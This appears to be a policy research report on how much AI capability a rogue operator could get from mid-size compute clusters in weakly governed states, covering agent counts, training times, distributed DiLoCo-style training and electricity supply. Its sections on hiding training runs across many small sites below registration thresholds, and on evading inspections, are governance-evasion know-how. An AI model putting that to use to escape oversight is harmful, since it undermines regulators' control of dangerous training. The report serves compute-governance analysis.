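Published benchmarks look far better, but they are easy to misread. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the company tests chips by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents, including pauses and helper agents. Its *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports 3,976 tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving 50. SemiAnalysis prices the 3,976 as "total" tokens, which appears to mean that most are input, much of it straight from the cache, so dividing by 50 to get 80 copies per chip probably overstates the number. If agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for ordinary coding work, the chip writes about 150 tokens a second and supports three copies. If they read 128, it supports fewer than one. At those ratios, 10,000 H100-equivalents would run roughly 3,000 to 13,000 copies of Kimi K3, compared with 96,000 according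 to the formula.

Older chips do even worse with the newest models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that chips of the H100's generation struggle to run Kimi K3 at all. This matters for weakly governed states, where second-hand H100s may be easier to get than new chips. One cluster could support several times as many agents as another with the same number of H100-equivalents.

Some of the gap will close without new hardware. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that better software alone raised throughput on the DeepSeek-R1 model by 2.7 times in six months. Model designers are also shrinking the KV cache. *Build with DeepSeek V4 using NVIDIA Blackwell and GPU-accelerated endpoints* summarizes Nvidia's claim that DeepSeek V4 has a 90% smaller KV cache than V3.2 and uses 73% fewer FLOP per token. Both claims come from a company that sells the chips, but they fit a broader estimate in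 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

A mid-size cluster in late 2026 could probably run a few thousand to some tens of thousands of copies of the largest open models. With a smaller model and a competent operator, 100,000 copies is plausible.

### Long reasoning reduces the number of workers

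A cluster also does the work of fewer people than it has copies, because reasoning at length about a hard problem, or trying it several times, uses many more tokens than a quick answer. If a difficult task takes a hundred parallel attempts, a cluster with 100,000 copies can work on only a thousand such tasks at once. The first models that match top human experts may need this much compute to do so, in which case expert-level work from them would be scarce at first, even inside the hubs.

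A small site must choose between running many copies of a model that each use little compute per task and running a few that each use much more. An operator sending fraudulent emails would choose many copies, while someone looking for a new flaw in a well-defended computer system would probably need more compute per copy.

### How many copies would matter

Nobody has established how many copies would make a rogue population dangerous, but researchers have tried to convert computing power into labor. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the tokens that models process in a day with the tokens a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. In October 2025 it estimated about 7 million digital workers. OpenAI probably had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, and roughly half of them ran models for customers. Dividing the workers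 among that half gives about eight per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a mid-size cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could run about 80,000 digital workers.

That would be a very large workforce if each digital worker could replace a person. But Epoch AI counts only tasks that models can already do, and many jobs also include tasks that they can't. When Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

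Numbers from AI companies may be a better guide. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. By the formula, running them takes 3,000 H100s. At the lower throughput measured for Kimi K3, it would take between 23,000 and 110,000 H100-equivalents if all the agents were writing at once, and fewer if many of them were waiting for a program to finish. So a mid-size cluster could probably run a number of agents of the same order as a leading AI company finds useful. This comparison will date quickly, because OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

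Anthropic's agents also have a great deal of other compute to work with, which agents on a remote cluster would lack. This matters because AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company in late 2027 will use 6% of its compute to run a million AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents that split its chips in the same ratio would have about 1,500 for the agents and 8,500 for experiments. The agents could look for better algorithms, as Barnett fears, but they could test their ideas only at a small scale.

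The hubs' advantage is very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. A mid-size cluster is about 0.6% of OpenAI's total and less than 0.1% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then operating worldwide. The gap is widening, because the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI puts shipments of Google's TPU chips through one supplier, Broadcom, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to a mid-size cluster every eleven hours.

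These ratios are reassuring only for harms that resemble a contest, such as rogue agents trying to break into computers that many more agents are defending, or competing with legitimate firms for money. In those cases, the rogue agents' share of the world's compute should matter a good deal. The million AI researchers in *AI 2027* think 50 times as fast as people, at 500 words a second. Their output would equal that of about 13 million copies in the base case, more than a hundred times what a mid-size cluster could produce even on the formula's generous assumptions. *Counting AGIs*, an older collection of forecasts, includes predictions of 30 million to 100 million copies or human-equivalents running on the hubs' chips.

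The ratio would matter much less for a new pathogen, because a defender with a hundred times more compute would still have to make and distribute a vaccine. The danger would depend on the absolute number of copies and how capable each one is, and a small number could be enough. From compute alone, we can conclude only that a mid-size cluster can run enough agents to make up a serious organization but is far too small to rival the hubs.

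### The time it takes to train a model

For training, the calculation is simpler:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

Chips work more efficiently when training models than when running them, because in training they process large batches of text at once. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Those figures imply 40% utilization.

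The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. Companies have mostly stopped publishing such details, so newer figures are guesswork. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, and projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028. The 2026 figure is about half of what growth of five times a year from Grok 4 would give.

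| Training run | FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 58 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| Unofficial guess for a 2026 model | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 years | just over a year | 38 days |
| Projection for 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 158 years | 16 years | 19 months |

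All the times assume 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. H100s are about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a developer who can train that way could halve the times.

Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to let a training run last more than a year, since better methods would overtake it. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than was used to train any model before Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI lists as the first above 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed that amount by the start of 2027, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s that started training now would finish far behind the frontier. A room-size cluster is much too small, since a hundred H100s would need 16 years to match the compute used to train GPT-4.

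Training near the frontier therefore takes at least a large cluster, and soon a frontier one, unless the operator can combine several sites. Few countries have that much compute in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that even Britain, Germany and Japan play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, or slightly less than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A weakly governed state that hosted a large cluster would have a bigger site than Huawei's.

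The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests this is because companies test many training recipes before committing to a long run. Grok 4 used more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, possibly because its recipe lagged behind. A rogue developer could run fewer experiments by copying published methods, though the best ones are often secret.

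### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference and has the same low utilization.

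This can make a training run much longer than the table shows. Suppose half of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run is spent generating attempts at 10% utilization, and the other half is ordinary training at 40%. On 100,000 H100s, the ordinary half takes 72 days and the attempts take 289, for a total of 361 days instead of 145. Long reasoning adds more time because each attempt contains more tokens.

But reinforcement learning also helps smaller operators, who can start from an open model's weights, skip the first and most centralized stage of training, and use all their compute to improve the model at particular tasks. Partly for this reason, Barnett counts a model as dangerous if somebody could modify it to do serious harm. A mid-size cluster might do useful work of this sort in months. How far it could improve an open model beyond its original abilities is uncertain, and may matter more to a small operator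 than the cost of a full frontier run.

### Algorithmic progress

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Barnett cites rates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. We can use these rates to estimate how soon a smaller cluster could train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Reduction per year | 100,000 chips fall to 10,000 in | 100,000 chips fall to 100 in |
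|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 20 months |

The high end is hard to believe as a steady rate. Progress at 60 times a year would have cut the compute needed to train a model of GPT-4's quality by a factor of 216,000 in the three years after its release in March 2023. By March 2026, one H100 could have trained such a model from scratch in under three days. Nobody appears to have demonstrated anything like that. At 3 times a year, the same training would take 100 H100s about seven months, which is at least plausible.

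Whatever the rate of progress, a small site benefits only if its operator learns about the improvements. AI companies may keep them secret, and finding new ones takes experiments that a small site can't run. Barnett still rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make people forget a better method once they know it.

The hubs benefit from the same methods and keep adding chips. If their training runs continue to grow five times a year, a site with a tenth of the compute for a frontier run today will have a fiftieth next year. An operator who wants to compete with the best models will therefore fall further behind, but one who needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to design a pathogen, gets closer every year without buying more chips.

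## Whether training can be split among several modest sites

Ten mid-size clusters together have as many chips as one large cluster, and no country would have to host more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. If ten such sites could train one model together, weakly governed states could take part in training near the frontier without any of them building a data center as large as Huawei's at Horinger. Whether they can depends mostly on how much data the sites have to exchange, and how often.

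### Why chips exchange data at every step

The usual way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and receives its own share of each batch of text. From that share it computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, so the copies are identical when the next batch starts. The result is mathematically the same as if one computer had processed the whole batch.

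That equivalence holds only if the groups exchange gradients after every batch. A group that skipped an exchange would have a slightly different copy of the model from the rest, and its next gradient would fit its own copy better than theirs. Each exchange moves a lot of data because a gradient is about as large as the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the usual requirement at hundreds of gigabits a second between machines, with delays of a few microseconds. They estimate that one exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes on a home internet connection, while a data center finishes a whole training step in under a second.

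Any breakdown also stops the whole run, and breakdowns are frequent. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on a professionally run cluster, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Chips that share one copy of a large model exchange data even more often than separate copies do with each other, so the natural way to divide a training run among ten sites is to give each site at least one complete copy and its own share of the training text.

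### Ordinary training over long distances

Ordinary data parallelism can work across half a continent with enough fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites in a ring.

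The study considers a 100-day training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters. The run needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves just under five seconds for each. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second. A signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, about a tenth of that time. Transmitting the gradients takes nearly all the rest and requires links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

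The design is not much use to a rogue operator. Its smallest site has 300 MW, as much as the biggest of the large clusters. It also assumes that someone can bury dedicated fiber along thousands of kilometers of highway, which would be hard to arrange across several countries that are at war or have rival governments. But the study shows that distance itself is a minor problem. The sites need either extraordinary bandwidth or a training method that uses less of it.

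### DiLoCo, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method of the second kind in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500, using ordinary methods. These are the local steps.
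3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarizes everything that the site learned in those 500 steps.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. They apply the average to the original weights. This outer update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works better than simply averaging the models.
6. All the sites load the new weights and begin again.

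Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. After 500 local steps, it is 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at another, an average increase of 0.04. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.54. If the weight also rose in earlier rounds, the outer update raises it somewhat above 0.54.

The sites now exchange data once every 500 steps instead of at every step, but the result is no longer identical to training in one place. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 local steps between exchanges.

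A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into pieces and exchanges them one at a time. This avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round, and training continues during each transfer.

The sites can also send less precise numbers. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 2-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%. At 2 bits the error rose by 32%, so simple rounding can't go much below 4 bits. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.

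### A trillion parameters over a slow link

For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange sends 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and about 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s. If each step takes 20 seconds to compute, 500 local steps take 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

| Method | Time spent computing at 100 Gbit/s | Time spent computing at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 11% | 0.1% |
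| Exchange after 500 steps | 98% | 38% |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 99.6% | 71% |
| The same, with the transfer overlapping the computing | about 100% | about 100% |

At 100 Gbit/s, local steps alone nearly solve the communication problem. At 1 Gbit/s they aren't enough, because the exchange takes longer than the computing. Sending four-bit numbers cuts the exchange to 4,000 seconds, which fits within the next 10,000 seconds of computing if the sites compute and exchange data at the same time. The sites then need only a 400 Mbit/s link.

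The example is generous in two ways. Five hundred local steps is near the top of the range that researchers have tried, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues use 24. A 20-second step is also long. By the standard estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, a site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization takes 20 seconds to process 13 million tokens if all trillion parameters are active. If only 100 billion are active, as in a model like Kimi K3, it takes 2 seconds, so the site has a tenth of the time to send the same number of weights.

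### What developers have trained this way

Google designed its 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, for unreliable hardware. In earlier versions, the sites waited for one another at each exchange, so a slow or broken site delayed the rest. In the new version, each site trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. This program runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips.

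The Google team trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google's announcement of the work, says the connections ran at 2–5 Gbit/s and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that conventional training would need. The better evidence is that the distributed run was about as fast as the same method in a single data center.

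With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters also did about as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. An earlier study by some of the same researchers was less encouraging. As Epoch AI reads it, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result. Both studies found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but neither tested a model with close to a trillion parameters.

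*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest DiLoCo-type run published as of May 2026. Volunteers who could join or leave at any time trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. They compressed their updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. If this compression worked equally well for a trillion-parameter model, each exchange of updates would take two to four minutes at 1 Gbit/s, depending on the numerical precision of the updates before compression.

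The company 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections. The parameter count is weak evidence of the training run's scale without the amount of training, which the release omits.

Avraham and colleagues instead placed different layers of the model on different machines, so no machine had to hold all of it. In 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster.

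These are considerable feats of engineering, but the models are small compared with frontier models. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimated figure for Grok 4. A single site with 10,000 H100s could do that much computation in a day and a half.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible but doubts that volunteers will pool enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power to match GPT-4's training compute in about 100 days. An operator with ten mid-size clusters would have far more computing power,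 so the doubt about volunteers doesn't apply to it, but it would have difficulty acquiring the chips.

### Reinforcement learning splits more easily

Reinforcement learning suits scattered sites better than the first stage of training does. A site that generates attempts at a task needs only an occasional copy of the weights, which can be a few updates old, and it sends back mostly text. The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts from more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights.

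The previous section's example run was half reinforcement learning, and generating attempts took 289 of its 361 days. Most of that chip time could be spread over sites with modest links. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes a little over an hour to download at 1 Gbit/s, so a site could refresh its copy of the model several times a day.

### A simulation of hidden training

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how far a developer could get by hiding a training run in many tiny sites. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Barnett, uses the strictest threshold anyone has proposed, from a draft treaty that would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated developer keeps every site at or below that size, has ordinary broadband of 100 Mbit/s, and can train for up to two years.

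The simulator starts with the total FLOP that the chips perform and multiplies it by a series of efficiency factors:

effective compute = total FLOP × infrequent exchange × compression × divergence between copies

Infrequent exchange causes a loss of 2–10%, and compression a loss of about 1%. Most of the loss comes from divergence, because the averages become less useful as the number of copies rises. The divergence factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. When a developer splits a model across two or more sites because it is too big for one, the simulator adds a fourth factor for the damage caused by compressing the traffic between the model's layers.

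By this measure, 34 sites with $31 million of hardware in total could exceed 10^25 FLOP, the point at which European law imposes extra duties on developers. Exceeding 10^26, the threshold in California's law, would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

Rahman's own numbers give reason to doubt his conclusion that such a developer could match current frontier models. Tiny sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a small model on far too much text. Corrected for this, the 10^26 FLOP run is equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of efficient training, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Rahman says the correction is too harsh when the excess training is moderate, but here the model gets 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size.

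Rahman also extrapolated the efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. He considers it a robust finding that developers could cross the legal thresholds, but he considers the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

He also rates six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
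|---|---|---|
| Capping internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Registering chips and verifying their location | High | Medium |
| Rewarding whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Limiting the memory of unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Inspecting suspected sites at short notice | Medium | Medium |

Only the ratings for the bandwidth and memory measures are based on simulations; the others are Rahman's judgment. Cutting the connection from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Rahman still rejects bandwidth caps because they would burden everyone else and a determined developer could get a faster connection. The memory limit raises the cost of the same run by about half and requires roughly five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. More sites mean more employees who might talk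 and more purchases for investigators to trace.

Several of these measures depend on a government that can carry them out. An inspector needs safe access to the building, and a whistleblower needs someone to call and a reason to expect protection. Where the state is weak, the chip registry is probably the most useful of the six, since much of the registry work can be done before the chips arrive. But most chips already in use can't report their location, and an operator could mix old, unregistered chips with newer ones.

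### Ten mid-size sites

An operator with ten sites of 10,000 H100s each would avoid the worst of the losses in Rahman's simulation. Each site would have 800 terabytes of chip memory, more than enough for a trillion-parameter model, so the operator would not have to train a small model for longer than is efficient. Training ten copies of the model, one per site, is also within the range researchers have tested, though they have not tested it with a model this large.

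Google's newest experiments suggest almost no loss at ten sites. The earlier Google study, extended from eight sites to ten, suggests that the same result would take nearly 1.6 times as much compute. In Rahman's simulator, with smaller models and slower links, seven sites keep about 60% of the compute. A loss of between zero and 40% seems a fair range. One cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 145 days for a run the size of Grok 4's, so the ten sites would need five to eight months. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the unofficial guess for a 2026 model, would take them 12 to 21 months.

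The links between sites need more bandwidth than the simple example suggests. When ten sites pass their updates around a ring, each site sends 1.8 times the size of the update, and a model with few active parameters leaves less time between exchanges. The figures below assume a trillion parameters, 4-bit numbers, and transfers that take place entirely while the sites are computing.

| Model and schedule | Time between exchanges | Link needed at each site |
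|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, 500 local steps | 2.8 hours | 0.7 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion active, 500 local steps | 17 minutes | 7 Gbit/s |
| All parameters active, 24 local steps | 8 minutes | 15 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion active, 24 local steps | 48 seconds | 150 Gbit/s |

Compression like Covenant's and processing more text in each step would both lower all of these. A competent operator could probably manage with a few gigabits a second at each site, which is a small fraction of one submarine cable's capacity but much more than a household connection. The signal's travel time hardly matters, because sending the data takes much longer. A cut cable matters more, although a site that loses its link can keep training alone for a while.

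Low-communication training is especially valuable where power or network connections often fail. If each of ten sites works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all ten will be working at once only 35% of the time. Ordinary training would stop whenever one site was down. With Google's method the other sites carry on, so the operator gets about 90% of the possible computing. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, with a failure about every half minute, eight independent groups of chips did 88% of the possible work. Ordinary training did 58% when it could continue on the surviving chips and 27% when it could not.

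Returning after a long outage is harder. The site has to fetch the current weights and the training program's running averages from another site. Together these are about three times the size of the model. For a trillion parameters that is 6 terabytes, which takes more than 13 hours to transfer at 1 Gbit/s. Google's system requires a returning site to catch up within one full round of exchanges. If a round is 500 steps of 20 seconds each, that takes a link of nearly 5 Gbit/s, several times what the training itself needs. Google simulated chip failures but not a month-long site outage, such as a militia could cause by blocking fuel deliveries.

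Even when the run is split, each site is still a training cluster of 10,000 chips that needs a fast internal network and hands-on maintenance, so the operator needs ten skilled crews. Each site also holds a complete copy of the model, so a commander who seizes one gets everything trained so far.

Each of ten sites would use less than a tenth of the power of a large cluster and would be less conspicuous from above, but the operator would have to arrange ten deliveries of chips and ten sets of local protectors. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one discovery would be 65%. Investigators could then find the other sites by tracing that site's suppliers, payments and network connections.

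Stopping the run would be harder than finding part of it. Shutting down one of ten equal sites would remove a tenth of the operator's computing power, and training would continue at the other nine. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network. If the ten sites were in ten weakly governed countries, coordinated visits would require ten governments or local commanders to act at about the same time, or a foreign power willing to act without them.

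## Whether the electricity is there: grids, dams, flared gas and generators

A mid-size cluster draws 12–23 MW in total, and nearly every country, including Somalia, generates more than that. The difficulty is getting that much power to one building and keeping it on through the night, the dry season and renewed fighting. Some weakly governed countries could not run a larger cluster even with all the electricity they generate.

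### What the national grids can carry

The table compares seven national electricity supplies with the assumed total power of a mid-size cluster (20 MW), a large cluster (200 MW) and a frontier cluster (1.2 GW).

| Country | Approximate supply | Mid-size | Large | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 300 MW or less | 7% | two thirds | 4 times the supply |
| Congo | 3 GW | 0.7% | 7% | 40% |
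| Nigeria | 4.5 GW | 0.4% | 4% | 27% |
| Ethiopia | 5.6 GW | 0.4% | 4% | 21% |
| Libya | 8 GW | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| Venezuela | 12 GW | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Iraq | 27 GW | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The figures for Congo, Ethiopia and Somalia are installed capacity, and the others are roughly what the grid delivers when demand is high. Ethiopia's figure comes from CryptoNewz's *As Bitcoin Mining Grows, 57 Million Ethiopians Remain in the Dark* and predates the full output of the country's largest dam. The rest are rounded and could be off by a fifth or more, but that would make little difference overall.

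A room-size cluster needs about as much electricity as a mid-sized hotel, so the national supply hardly matters. A mid-size cluster would use a small share of the electricity supply everywhere in the table except Somalia, which has no national grid. Private companies there sell electricity from their own diesel and solar plants over separate networks, and the cluster's 20 MW would be a large part of any one company's output.

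A large cluster would be one of the biggest electricity customers in most of these countries. A frontier cluster would use as much power as a major city, and Epoch AI calculates that Seattle uses 1 GW on average. Iraq is the only country in the table where a frontier cluster would take less than a tenth of the supply, and its supply already falls more than 10 GW short of demand in summer.

### From the power plant to the substation

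Installed capacity is the power a country's generators could produce together if they all worked and had fuel or water. But an operator needs firm power, meaning power available at a particular substation at any hour.

Nigeria's power plants have a combined rating of about 13 GW, but the grid usually delivers 4 to 5 GW. Some units are broken, others have no gas, and the transmission lines could not carry the full 13 GW anyway. The whole grid also collapsed about a dozen times in 2024.

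Countries that rely on a few dams are particularly vulnerable to failures on long transmission lines. *Venezuela refuerza dependencia fósil para rehacer su economía a contracorriente del mundo* (Barbar, 2026) reports the Venezuelan environment minister's claim that 80% of the country's electricity is hydroelectric. Most of it comes from the Guri dam in the southeast, hundreds of kilometers from the main cities. In March 2019 a failure on the lines from Guri, probably caused by a brush fire, blacked out most of the country for days.

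Electricity reaches local customers through a substation, where a transformer lowers the voltage. A rural substation may have a total capacity of only 5 or 10 MW. Connecting a 20 MW customer there requires a new transformer and often a new high-voltage line, however large the national surplus is.

When a grid is short of power, someone decides who goes without. Presidential palaces, hospitals and export industries commonly get a line that the utility doesn't switch off. An operator with money or a powerful ally might get the same treatment, though an ally's help would last only as long as the ally's influence. National outage hours are therefore a poor guide to the supply one favored building would get.

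### Ethiopia's spare hydropower

Bitcoin miners have already tried moving computers that use a lot of electricity to poor countries. A mining machine makes vast numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays new Bitcoin to whoever finds an answer. A machine earns the same anywhere, so miners look for the cheapest electricity.

Ethiopia had some of the cheapest electricity. It has big dams but too few lines to distribute their power. Addis Fortune (2025) reports that the grid covers a quarter of the country's land and that only 22% of Ethiopians have a legal, metered connection. *Ethiopia Flirts with a ‘Kazakhstan Moment’ as Bitcoin Miners Weigh Exit* (Awol, 2025) cites estimates that up to 30% of the energy in the grid is stranded, either because the lines can't carry it or because nobody needs it at that hour.

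In 2022 Ethiopia's government permitted "data mining", although trading cryptocurrency remained illegal. By early 2024 at least 21 mining firms had licenses, all but two of them Chinese. The state utility, Ethiopian Electric Power, charged them a flat 3.14 US cents per kilowatt-hour and took payment in foreign currency. Twenty-five firms were running by mid-2025 and nearly 20 more were on a waiting list, according to Mariblock's *Ethiopia halts new crypto mining permits as power capacity reaches limit*.

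CryptoNewz reports that miners were allotted 600 MW, enough for two to four large clusters. They may have used considerably more. The utility earned $220 million from miners in its 2024–25 financial year, enough to pay for 800 MW around the clock at the flat rate. It then reported over $82 million for a single quarter. If all of that came from electricity at the old price, the miners were drawing about 1.2 GW by late 2025, as much as a frontier site.

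At least 25 companies shared this power, and Ethiopia has a stronger state than Somalia. But the Ethiopian government had fought a civil war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 and was still fighting insurgents in two other regions. A country can evidently lose control of much of its territory and still have a utility that delivers hundreds of megawatts to foreign computing companies.

The miners used a lot of electricity by local standards. Live Bitcoin News' *Ethiopia freezes new crypto mining permits to ease pressure on power grid* reports that 60% of the utility's electricity went to households, 27% to miners, 7% to exports and 6% to industry. If the miners' share was 600–800 MW, households used about 1.3–1.8 GW, or 20–25 watts for each of the roughly 70 million people with electricity. A 200 MW cluster would use as much as eight to ten million of those people use at home.

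In June 2025, however, the Ethiopian Investment Commission stopped issuing mining licenses, and the utility soon refused new power contracts as well. TheEnergyMag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) reports that the utility's chief executive said in August that he meant to end existing contracts too, after internal projections that mining could take a third of the national supply that year. CoinGeek notes that the utility had signed its first power contract with a miner less than two years earlier.

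A few weeks later a minister said miners were still welcome if they used stranded energy. The utility then announced price increases of about 30% in December 2025, 24% in July 2026 and 28% in July 2027. Together they would more than double the tariff, to about 6.5 cents. QRB Labs, an Ethiopian firm that hosts foreigners' machines, predicted that over 90% of the country's mining would be unprofitable by 2027. QRB was arguing for lower prices, so its forecast may be too gloomy, but some miners were already considering leaving.

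The doubling of Ethiopia's electricity tariff threatened the miners but would hardly affect an AI operator. Electricity takes about 60% of a miner's revenue. Hyperstack rented out H100s for Kimi K3 at $2 an hour each, and a chip in a mid-size cluster uses 1.2–2.3 kW, including cooling and losses. Power for that chip would cost 4–7 cents an hour at the old Ethiopian tariff and 8–15 cents at the new one. An AI operator could therefore outbid miners and most factories for a dam's surplus power, and would be worth more to the official who allocates it.

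Getting permission was slow even for companies that applied openly. QRB Labs got its license in 2021 but took three years to start operating. A Venezuelan entrepreneur, Bernardo Medina, told Awol that he paid a $200,000 deposit for a 30 MW permit but never received the permit. BitCity, which had a 10 MW site and plans for hundreds of megawatts, held back because the agencies it dealt with did not coordinate.

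### Paraguay and Congo

Paraguay owns half of the 14 GW Itaipú dam on its border with Brazil, and for decades it sold most of its share to Brazil because it couldn't use the power itself. This surplus allowed cryptocurrency miners to get very large connections. The Canadian company HIVE took over a partly built 200 MW site at Yguazú in early 2025 and had it running within the year. That is enough power for a large compute cluster. Paraguay has also raised miners' tariffs and raided unlicensed sites, as growing domestic demand has used up more of the surplus.

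Paraguay has a functioning government and a reliable dam next to a big industrial neighbor. Congo's grid is unreliable and its government doesn't control the east, but the country has far more potential hydropower than Paraguay. The two existing Inga dams on the lower Congo River are rated at almost 1.8 GW combined, though some of their turbines have often been out of order. A transmission line about 1,700 km long carries part of their output to the copper mines in the southeast, passing over many villages without electricity.

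Those mines are the best evidence of how much power a rich private customer can get in Congo. The owners of the Kamoa-Kakula copper mine paid to repair a 178 MW turbine at Inga II in exchange for power. The work took about four years, and the mine has also needed diesel generators because the grid is unstable. So a buyer with capital, time to wait and government approval can get enough power for a large cluster. The approval is essential because the state owns the turbine, the dam and the power line.

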